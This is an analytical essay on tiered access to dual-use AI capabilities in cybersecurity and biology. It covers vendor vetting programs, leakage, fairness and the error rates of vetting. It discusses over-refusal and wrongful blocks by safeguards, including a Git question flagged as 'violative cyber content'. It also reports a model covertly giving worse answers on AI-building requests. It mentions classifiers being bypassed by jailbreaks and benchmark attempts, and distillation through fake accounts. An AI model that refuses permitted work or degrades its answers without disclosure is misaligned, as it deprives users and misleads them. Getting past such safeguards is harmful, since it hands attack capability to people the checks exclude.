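# Fairness and Leakage in Tiered Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

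## What tiered access is and why it raises two worries

Tiered access means giving some users of an AI system capabilities that its provider withholds from the rest. An access tier is a class of users who may use a given set of capabilities under given conditions. The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve some of their models' cybersecurity capabilities for vetted users, meaning people or organizations that have passed a check by the company or a government. Anthropic does the same for much of biology. Everyone else uses a version that blocks or weakens those capabilities.

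The idea predates the products that use it. *Structured access* (2022) described "use controls", which govern who may use an AI system and for what purpose, and pointed out that a developer can build them into the procedure for getting access instead of into the software. Its example was a language model whose developer does not want it used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical material from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wanted a diagnostic tool.

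Tiered access raises two worries. The first is that some honest people get a powerful tool while others do not, and those left out may have no good reason to accept this. The second is that one careless or dishonest user with access can pass a restricted capability to the people it was meant to be kept from.

### Abilities that serve both sides

A dual-use capability is one that can be used for both protection and attack. The standard case in cybersecurity is finding flaws in software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. A company's engineer might type it to patch the program, and an intruder might type it to break in. Both would get the same list of flaws, and the model has no information about how each will use it.

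In biology, Anthropic tested its models on a step in the design of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into the body. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Without any training for the task, they did better than specialized protein models. This skill could help researchers develop gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Often, beneficial and dangerous work involve the same science. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that nobody can make a live vaccine without growing the pathogen it protects against.

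### Release, refuse or sort

A provider whose model has such an ability can release it to everyone, refuse it to everyone, or sort its users.

The most complete form of release is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Open release also cannot be undone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once developers publish the weights, they can no longer monitor use, ban abusers or withdraw the model.

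The drawbacks of refusing everyone are easier to overlook because they fall on people who would have done no harm. Developers can try to remove the knowledge from the model, a technique called unlearning, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that this could make the model useless for legitimate researchers. Developers can instead filter requests, but this is not always the safe option, because filters can stop defenders. *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, by fdaudens, describes how staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, first took attack data to commercial models while investigating an attack. The providers' filters misclassified the material as a request to help with an attack and blocked it, so the team turned to GLM-5.2, an unrestricted open model.

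The case for sorting users is that a filter has only the text of a request to go on, and the text does not establish who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes two resulting errors, over-refusal, which turns away legitimate users, and under-refusal, which helps malicious ones. Attackers can exploit under-refusal by breaking a plainly harmful question into innocuous ones that would each pass a filter. They can also invent a reassuring story in the chat, but they have more trouble faking an identity check, an employer or a government biosafety certificate. Wybitul therefore proposes refusing ambiguous requests unless the user holds the right credential. An identity check costing under $2 might be enough for moderately risky material, while high-risk material would require a professional certification.

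Wybitul's argument is strongest on over-refusal. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users lose nothing and some of them gain. Safety does not suffer either, provided the checks deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. Wybitul assumes this without testing it, so the worry about leakage remains. Wybitul also acknowledges a fairness problem, since certificates that exist only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere, and notes that tying real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance.

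### One model, two levels of safeguards

A company could restrict a whole model to a small group, but then everyone else would lose its harmless abilities too. The DeepMind paper describes an alternative in which all tiers share one widely available model, and a permission check applies only when a request involves a dual-use capability.

Anthropic's launch of 9 June 2026 came close to this design. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers from Project Glasswing, a program run with the US government. Anthropic described the two models as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had gone to about 150 organizations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

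Fable 5 relies on safeguard classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI models that flag dangerous-looking requests and answers. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities). When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5, and the user received a notice. Mythos 5 ran for Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted. For biologists, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the cybersecurity ones. Each exemption therefore applies only to its own field, so a vetted virologist would have no more access to hacking tools than a member of the public.

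Rerouting takes away only what the stronger model can do and the weaker one cannot. That is probably a lot for long, complicated attacks, but it may be very little for routine security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is too strong a claim for the milder ones. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's classifiers and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and models from other companies could find the same vulnerabilities.

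Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to also trigger on a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Even so, the classifiers triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions, and in the rest the public got what was effectively Mythos 5.

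That figure is an average over everyone, but most people never ask about virology, and the burden falls on a few professions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it cut biology-related reroutings by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions, but acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Wybitul estimates that a crude filter on all pathogen-related questions would affect only 0.85% of queries, but this is also an average, and the affected queries can make up nearly all of one person's work.

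The line between the tiers has since moved. In June, only vetted users could use the models to look for software vulnerabilities. Later that year, with the successor pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic allowed this in the public version too, but continued to reroute requests to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

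### Leakage and diffusion

Leakage occurs when a restricted capability or its dangerous products reach people who were not admitted to the restricted tier. An employee of a vetted company could leak the capability by lending out a login, or leak a product by selling a list of unpatched flaws found with the model. The buyer of that list would not need access to the model.

Diffusion happens when developers outside the tier independently build the same capability, so it would continue even if no vetted user leaked anything. AISI measured its pace in cybersecurity by checking which older closed models the best open-weight models could match. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the most cyber-capable closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours,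 it got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a research organization, uses a different index and puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

The measured gap suggests that a tier gives defenders who have the strongest models time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. It does not support the stronger conclusion that tiers are already pointless. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues for that conclusion on the grounds that freely available models are now extremely useful for offensive work, so nobody can keep such capabilities in benign hands. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's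 GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and that no conclusions about other fields can be drawn from cybersecurity tests alone.

The distinction between leakage and diffusion matters when assigning blame and choosing a remedy. Better vetting can reduce leakage but not diffusion. If diffusion will bring an ability to everyone within half a year, a leak does most of its damage by making the ability available sooner, so a leak in the first week does far more harm than one in the fifth month.

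Two cases fit neither term neatly. Someone who tricks Fable 5's classifiers (a "jailbreak") gets a restricted ability without help from a vetted user, so the failure is in the public tier's safeguards and is little evidence about whether vetted users deserve trust. A rival who distills a model through fake public accounts has not used the restricted tier, but has not developed the ability independently either.

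### What "fair" can mean here

Complaints about tiered access often run together several different things.

Distributive fairness concerns who receives the benefits and who bears the risks. A biologist who cannot use Fable 5 for drug research has a distributive complaint when a vetted competitor can use Mythos.

Procedural fairness is fairness in how a decision is made, explained and corrected. OpenAI has said it wants to admit users by "objective criteria and methods", in the words of Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. A company could meet this procedural aim while admitting very few people.

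An episode from the June launch shows that fixing the procedure for restricting access need not change how access is distributed. Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give worse answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, records the anger that followed. Anthropic quickly switched to refusing such requests openly or sending them to the weaker model with a notice. This fixed the procedure, but people who wanted the strongest model's help in building AI still could not have it. The newsletter kept objecting for that reason and asked for a level playing field between Anthropic and the developers who might compete with it.

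Perceived fairness is how fair an arrangement seems to the people it affects, which can differ from how fair it is. People can accept an arrangement that excludes them. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026, the software developer Willison (2026), who said he was among those left out, called the arrangement "a reasonable trade-off" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, because he found the danger credible and expected the extra time to be used for repairs. He is one blogger, and his livelihood did not depend on the decision, but others may accept exclusion for similar reasons.

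Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide, or people's belief in that right. It can be in doubt even when the decision is sensible. Someone can agree that some users should not have Mythos 5 and still ask why a private company should choose which ones, or whether the US government had good grounds for the export controls that took both models offline for part of June 2026.

### Narrow tiers and wide ones

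A narrow tier excludes honest people, many of whom defend something that attackers will target. They go without the tools that approved users have during the months before the capabilities become widely available. Widening the tier gives more of these people access but also increases the number of people who might leak the capabilities.

The second problem can grow quickly as more organizations are admitted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each organization has a chance *p* of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year among *n* organizations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 14% for 150 organizations and more than 99% for 5,000.

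The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Organizations differ in how well they guard their access, so the order in which a provider admits them matters as well as the number. Leaks may also differ in severity, from exposing one flaw in one program to exposing a login to the whole model. *p* may also change as a tier grows. Checks may get sloppier with volume, while people who feel fairly treated may guard their access better or have less reason to borrow someone else's. A provider can also reduce the problem by moving an ability out of the tier, as Anthropic did when it let the public search for vulnerabilities and kept exploit-writing for vetted users.

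## How AI companies sort users into tiers

Anthropic's first restricted tier was a list of partners the company picked. It has since become a program with an application form, three levels and a long page of rules. OpenAI also runs restricted programs in cybersecurity and biology. The details of these programs determine which honest people get access and how easily someone with access could pass a capability on to others.

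### From Project Glasswing to an open application

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in widely used software with Claude Mythos Preview. Eleven outside organizations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so members could do a lot of scanning before paying.

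On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, to the original 50 or so, bringing the total to roughly 200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. TechSpot's figure of about 150 for Mythos Preview probably counts only the June additions. Anthropic wanted to go further, but wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built.

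In April Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.7 with new blocks on cybersecurity requests, and it opened the original Cyber Verification Program (CVP) so that security professionals outside Glasswing could ask to have some of those blocks lifted. The program covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos, so for six months chosen partners had the strongest model while everyone else could at best apply for fewer restrictions on a weaker one.

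In August Anthropic tried a third arrangement when it began running Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws, on Mythos 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes the product as a public beta for customers on Claude's Enterprise plan. Anthropic also promised, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, to put the model into its partners' defense tools and to expand the CVP. Customers who buy a scan get the restricted model's work on their own code, which is much less than unrestricted use of the model.

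The expansion came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing and the CVP into one program with three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. With the merger, Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. More than 33,000 had so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey.

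These numbers are large, but they count flaws found, which protects nobody until someone fixes them. Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It launched two more schemes that day. One sends models, engineers and threat research to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. The other offers open-source projects regular free scans by Anthropic's strongest models, so volunteer maintainers can benefit without passing the checks for a restricted tier.

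### The three tiers

Most programmers do not need to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, because anyone can use the public models to review code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on those models as conservative enough to block most other cyber work. The program is meant for people whose work these safeguards block.

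Defense Access is the lowest tier. It covers responding to security breaches, analyzing malware, and confirming suspected vulnerabilities. Organizations can apply, as can individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers, and bug bounty hunters, who look for security flaws in return for rewards. The tier requires a paid plan of any kind and has no default limit on the number of users per organization.

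Red Team Access also lets users carry out authorized attacks. These include red teaming, in which a group plays the attacker against its own organization or a client, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. Users can develop exploits as well. Only organizations can apply, and each can give access to at most 75 people.

Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for teams authorized to test attacks on systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. No more than 25 people per organization can use it. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access will suit most infrastructure operators. Applicants must list the activities that Red Team Access blocks them from carrying out, and Anthropic and the US government review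 every application together.

Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they were already using. A software maker that joined in April because its products are widely used can therefore be in a tier that newcomers can enter only by proving they have authority to test critical systems. Even "a small group of organizations" can include many people. If all 200 or so members filled 25 seats each, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access, though the real number could be well below that because many members may have small teams.

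### What an applicant has to show

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government-issued photo ID and a phone camera, because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. The applicant also describes their security work and accepts the terms. For an organization, one administrator applies on behalf of everyone. The organization must give its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that it meets the tier's security requirements.

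For Red Team Access, identity is not enough. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the program's support page, sets out different evidence for different kinds of applicant:

- An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name. This can be a recognized testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Authority to assign CVE numbers also counts.
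- A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
- A company's own red team must prove that the company has a security program, for example with a current audit certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. It names the team's leader and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies certificates, published work or a redacted test report.
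- A government red team gives the same account of its people and approvals, but does not have to prove that a wider security program exists.

A hypothetical firm of four testers opened eight months ago. All four hold certificates and their clients are happy, but the firm does not qualify through the smaller-firm route because its registration is too recent. If it had a CVE credit in its own name for finding one flaw, it could apply as an established firm instead. A freelancer with the same skills cannot apply for this tier as an individual.

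Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a page on the certificate issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Having everything on the list does not guarantee approval.

Anthropic's review times have changed with the program. In July 2026, when there was only one level, Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a review time of seven business days for all applications. By December the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though Anthropic warned that high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. Specialized Access has no target. An organization that asks for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits, so slow reviews mainly delay offensive work.

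### What stays blocked

Every tier still prohibits some uses, including mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Anthropic has tested how much a user's tier changes what its safeguards block. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Without Defense Access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With it, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded.

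The safeguards evidently account for most of the failures, since no attempt under Defense Access got past them and then failed because the model was not good enough. The four successes matter for leakage because Defense Access is the tier that individuals can join with a photo ID and a description of their work. Four in 50 is a low success rate for a single attempt, but a patient attacker would try repeatedly. Anthropic also monitors accounts, however, and would presumably notice one that kept triggering the safeguards. The benchmark does not measure the effect of that monitoring.

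It also doesn't show how often the safeguards interfere with honest defensive work. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some wrong blocks in every tier. Such blocks can also affect people who are not doing security work. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a developer's account of asking Claude Code, in April, for interesting ways to use a new setting in Git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code. The safeguards blocked the question as "violative cyber content".

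Wrong cybersecurity blocks fell by 60% with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic attributed part of the fall to its decision to let the public look for vulnerabilities. So some of the improvement came from a looser rule, not from classifiers getting better at telling good requests from bad ones. The effect for users is much the same, but a looser rule also lets through any bad requests in the same category.

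The 60% reduction is also relative. If the safeguards used to block half of a penetration tester's legitimate requests, they would now block a fifth, and the tester would still find the public model unusable. If they used to block one in a hundred, few people would have noticed even before the reduction. The figure of under 5% of sessions does not show how often legitimate requests are blocked, because it includes correct blocks as well as wrong ones.

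### Records, logins and customers

Anthropic requires members of the program to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, the program also requires that people be able to review what automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, does not yet support that kind of review, so the program is mostly unavailable there.

As an exception, organizations already exempt from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for their own internal work when they join. On Bedrock, only these organizations can join for now. Anthropic has fewer records to review if an exempt organization's account is misused. It plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store the records in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The company describes the system as giving customers the same privacy as zero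 retention while still being very good at preventing misuse. It expected to start offering the system in the fall of 2026, but by December it was not yet generally available.

The login rules guard against stolen accounts. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. Members must also replace their API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use an account, at least every seven days. Anyone who copies a key can use the account until the key expires. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys, and the second login step must be one that a fake website cannot capture.

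Red Team Access adds requirements for accounts on the company's own domain, devices that the organization controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access also requires a single company-wide login system and managed devices with malware protection. In Anthropic's developer console, both tiers work only with API keys turned off.

Anthropic can enforce some of these requirements itself. The console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply, and if an organization exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. But organizations only attest that they do background checks. Existing members keep their old security terms for the access they already had, so the newer rules do not automatically apply to the organizations that have been members longest.

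A member could also pass on a capability by selling it as a service. By default, members may use the program only on their own code, products and systems. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval for each service it offers. In an approved service, only the firm's staff may prompt the model and see its raw output, and the client receives a finished product that those staff have reviewed.

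By December Anthropic had also begun to consider defensive products that customers run themselves, as long as those customers cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. It was not accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, which would in effect admit every customer to the tier without an application. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal.

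### Refusals and wrong blocks

In October Anthropic published a list of reasons it might turn an organization down. The organization's main business might not be defensive, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers the legal environment, including the risk that someone diverts the capability or that an authority compels the organization to hand over access. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or put them to other uses.

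A rejected applicant could learn a little from this list. "The environment an organization operates in" could cover almost any firm in a country that Anthropic distrusts, and the list does not give the weight of each factor. By December the support page no longer included the list. According to the December version, rejected applicants can keep using the public models and can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence or after something has changed.

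Anthropic disclosed more about mistakes in its July page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. The company expected to decline some eligible applicants and to block some legitimate work by approved ones. It asked people to check first that they were using the right account and that the program could unlock the blocked activity. If they still thought there was a mistake, they could submit a form to report or appeal it. Neither the October nor the December page has such a form.

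Reapplying may work as well as an appeal when the problem is a missing document. It is less useful to someone who sent the right documents and got the wrong answer, because a second application does not require anyone to review what went wrong with the first. An approved user who is wrongly blocked gets advice to check that an administrator has assigned the access and that the work falls within the tier. If both are in order, the December page offers no further step. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Security clearances have raised the question of how good an appeal should be for decades, and a later section discusses it.

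### Biology

Access for biologists came later and involves fewer people. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted one-year Claude subscriptions. To qualify, the head of a lab must work at an academic or nonprofit research institution and pass a check. The head can then add the lab's other members. Passing this check did not unlock dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to the Opus models for now, because Fable still blocked their professional questions. Subscribers in other fields, such as astronomy, could use Fable, the strongest public model.

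By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a separate program, developed with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos-class models for research and development. It formally established the Life Sciences Verification Program, as this program is called, in September. Access granted for cybersecurity leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a company that works in both fields needs approval for each.

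OpenAI's biology program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open to select institutions that have a service agreement with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and how it intends to use the model. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though some blocks remain. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and describes its approach as conservative. It also offers GPT-Rosalind, a model made for the life sciences, only to approved customers.

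Vetting institutions makes sense in biology because working with a dangerous pathogen requires a laboratory, whereas security research requires only a computer. An institution can show how its laboratory controls materials and people. But a capable scientist at an institution without an OpenAI contract cannot get access, whatever her own record.

### OpenAI's route in cybersecurity

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. OpenAI began with a broad tier based mostly on identity and a small one above it, while Anthropic began with a small group of chosen partners and added a broad tier below.

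In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adjusted to refuse less security work, and offered it first to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed, and Anti-Abuse describes how OpenAI's Daybreak gives defenders access to it for specialized tasks. Anthropic varies only the safeguards between its tiers, while OpenAI has also trained separate models for its vetted users. The result is similar for someone outside the tier, but a provider that changes only the safeguards can move users between tiers without switching them to a different model.

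The table compares the main programs as they stood in late 2026, with Glasswing as it was before the merger.

| Program | Basis of trust | Individuals? | Terms after admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic's choice of organizations that secure important software | No | Members moved to Specialized Access in October without a new review for models they already used |
| CVP, Defense Access | Identity or business check, description of work, attested login security | Yes | Data retention unless exempt; no stated expiry; after a refusal, reapply in seven days |
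| CVP, Red Team Access | The above, plus credentials or a record of authorized testing | No | As for Defense Access, with at most 75 users and stricter login rules |
| CVP, Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | No | As for Red Team Access, with at most 25 users |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Identity check, or a request by an employer | Yes | OpenAI's usage policies still apply |
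| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access | Service agreement, biosafety and security controls, intended use | No | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects, with some blocks remaining |

Access granted under Anthropic's CVP has no expiry date, even though certificates lapse and testers change jobs. Administrators can add people without a new application, but everyone they add must meet the tier's security requirements and, in the upper two tiers, belong to the team named in the application. Member organizations therefore do much of the continuing vetting. Anthropic reserves the right to review a grant, but its support page sets no deadline for doing so.

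### Numbers the program pages leave out

Anthropic's program pages give targets for review times but not the number of applications or refusals. Without a refusal rate, an outsider cannot tell whether Defense Access is a formality or a serious hurdle. A single overall rate could hide unequal treatment, since the company could approve nearly every large American firm, refuse nearly every small foreign one, and still report a high approval rate. Rates by tier, country and size of applicant would reveal such differences.

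The pages also omit how many refusals Anthropic later reversed and how many members it has removed for misuse. The number of reversals would help applicants judge whether the process makes many mistakes. The number of removals is relevant to leakage but would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that members behave well or that Anthropic fails to notice misuse.

Anthropic has some reason to keep part of this private, because detailed statistics on who gets refused and why could help a dishonest applicant decide what to claim. That is a decent argument against publishing the exact weight of each criterion, but a much weaker one against publishing totals. If Anthropic disclosed that it refused, say, 30% of applicants for Red Team Access last quarter, an attacker would gain very little, while a small testing firm deciding whether to build its business on that access would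 learn a lot.

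## What vetting can establish, and the use of nationality in export licensing

Anthropic does not publish how often its checks go wrong, but the evidence it asks for gives some idea of where they might. A check on an applicant can test up to five things:

- Identity: is the applicant the person named on the form? An ID document and a live selfie are the usual evidence.
- Affiliation: do they belong to the organization they name? A company register, a work email address or a call to the employer can help.
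- Competence: can they do the work? Applicants can point to certificates, publications or past clients.
- Stated purpose: what do they want the access for? They can describe a project or produce a contract.
- Future conduct: will they keep to that purpose and guard their login? No document can settle this.

The evidence gets weaker down the list. A passport office recorded the applicant's identity long before the applicant had any reason to lie about it to an AI company. Affiliation is usually on record too, but people change jobs, and almost anyone can register a company. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a prosecution in Tampa in which the buyer of smuggled AI chips was, on paper, Janford Realtor, a firm that prosecutors say had never completed a real-estate deal.

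Competence is fairly easy to document, but it does not separate defenders from attackers. A certificate in offensive security proves that its holder can break into systems. Requiring one keeps out beginners, who might do damage by accident, but not skilled criminals, who can take the same exam.

Vetting can confirm one purpose without ruling out others. A signed contract proves that a penetration tester has a legitimate reason to want the tool, but the tester could still use it on someone else's network. To judge future conduct, a vetter can only look at past behavior and at pressures such as debt, as governments do before they grant security clearances. Even people who mean well lose laptops or move to careless employers.

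*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the problems of managing AI risk into "tame" ones, which have clear criteria for success, and "wicked" ones, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. It counts training a model to refuse harmful requests as tame and validating information about customers as wicked. The paper doesn't argue for this at length, but counting customer validation as wicked fits the list above, since people who want to pass a check can adapt to whatever evidence it requires.

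### What an identity check is for

Wybitul would have experts decide which credential each kind of material needs. They would first break a subject into pieces of knowledge, such as how to obtain, grow and purify a dangerous pathogen and how to run the specialized equipment. They would then rate how often each piece is used for harmless and harmful purposes, and choose a check for it. In a sample scheme for biology, basic facts need no check, CRISPR gene-editing protocols need an ID, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.

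A refusal would come with a note about which check the user still had to complete. In borderline cases the system could answer anyway and keep a more detailed log.

Wybitul sees ID checks mainly as a way to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, and doesn't expect them to pick out bad people. This claim is easier to defend than "verified users are safe", because an investigator can later find someone who has shown a passport, whatever their intentions were. But deterrence works best on people with something to lose. It does little against a foreign intelligence officer or anyone using another person's identity.

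Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper treats access restrictions as one of several defenses, alongside security, monitoring and changes to the model itself. A vetting mistake matters less if monitoring can catch it later, but these defenses are not independent. When a company admits someone to a restricted tier, it also switches off some of the safeguards that would otherwise have blocked them, so one vetting mistake weakens two defenses.

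One of the three main objections to checking users is that attackers can steal or borrow identities. A live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use but does not stop a criminal from paying someone with a clean record to apply. Some of the systems Wybitul suggests are weaker than a passport check. For example, anyone with an email address can join ORCID, a registry of researchers.

Another objection is that some honest people have no institution to vouch for them. Wybitul suggests that staff approve such people by hand until better credentials exist. That would help, but a reviewer checking documents from a country they know little about will probably be slow and inconsistent.

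Loss of privacy is the hardest objection to answer. A log of what named virologists ask about is sensitive in itself and would be valuable to spies. Wybitul recommends tools that study usage without exposing individuals, such as Anthropic's Clio, which summarizes patterns across many conversations. But an audit trail is only useful if someone can trace a request back to a person. A provider that keeps one can't offer full anonymity, though it can limit who may trace requests and when.

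### Why most refused applicants are honest

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 10 are malicious. The vetting check admits 95% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good check.

| | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 99,990 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Admitted | about 94,990 | 2 | about 1 in 47,500 |
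| Refused | about 5,000 | 8 | about 1 in 630 |

The check refuses eight of the ten malicious applicants (80%) and 5% of the honest ones. Because malicious applicants are so rare, more than 99.8% of the people it refuses are honest. A refused applicant is 16 times as likely to be malicious as a random applicant, but is still very unlikely to be malicious. About 6% of all applicants would have to be malicious for half of the refusals to be correct.

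A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against the applicant, and a company would be wrong to share its refusals with other companies as a list of suspects.

Making the check stricter can mean refusing many more honest people. Suppose a stricter version admits only 10% of malicious applicants but also only 85% of honest ones. One malicious person gets in instead of two, and about 15,000 honest people are refused instead of 5,000. If *H* is the harm the extra malicious user would have done and *c* is the harm of refusing one honest person, the stricter check is worthwhile only if *H* is greater than 10,000 × *c*. That could easily be true of someone trying to start an epidemic, but it is much less likely for someone who wants to deface websites.

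A second application helps honest applicants a lot if the check's mistakes are random. If everyone refused applies once more, only about 250 honest people are refused twice, while the expected number of malicious users admitted rises from 2 to 3.6. But many mistakes are not random. A researcher refused because she has no institution will still have none a week later, so Anthropic's offer to let people reapply after seven days doesn't help her. A malicious applicant can use the week to prepare better documents.

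Nobody knows how often vetting refuses honest people or admits malicious ones. A company could estimate its wrongful refusals by reviewing a sample of the people it turned away, but it has no similar way to count the malicious users it admitted.

### Nationality and deemed exports

Export officials face the same uncertainty, and they often resort to nationality as a test. Nationality is easy to check because it is on the passport. It is also relevant even when an applicant is honest, because a government can put pressure on its citizens and on companies in its territory.

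It is also very crude. In the invented example, suppose that 8,000 of the applicants come from a rival country, including 4 of the 10 malicious ones. People from that country are then more than seven times as likely to be malicious as everyone else. Barring them all would refuse 7,996 honest people to stop 4 malicious ones, whereas the individual check refuses fewer honest people and stops more malicious ones. The people barred also could not get the decision changed by sending better evidence.

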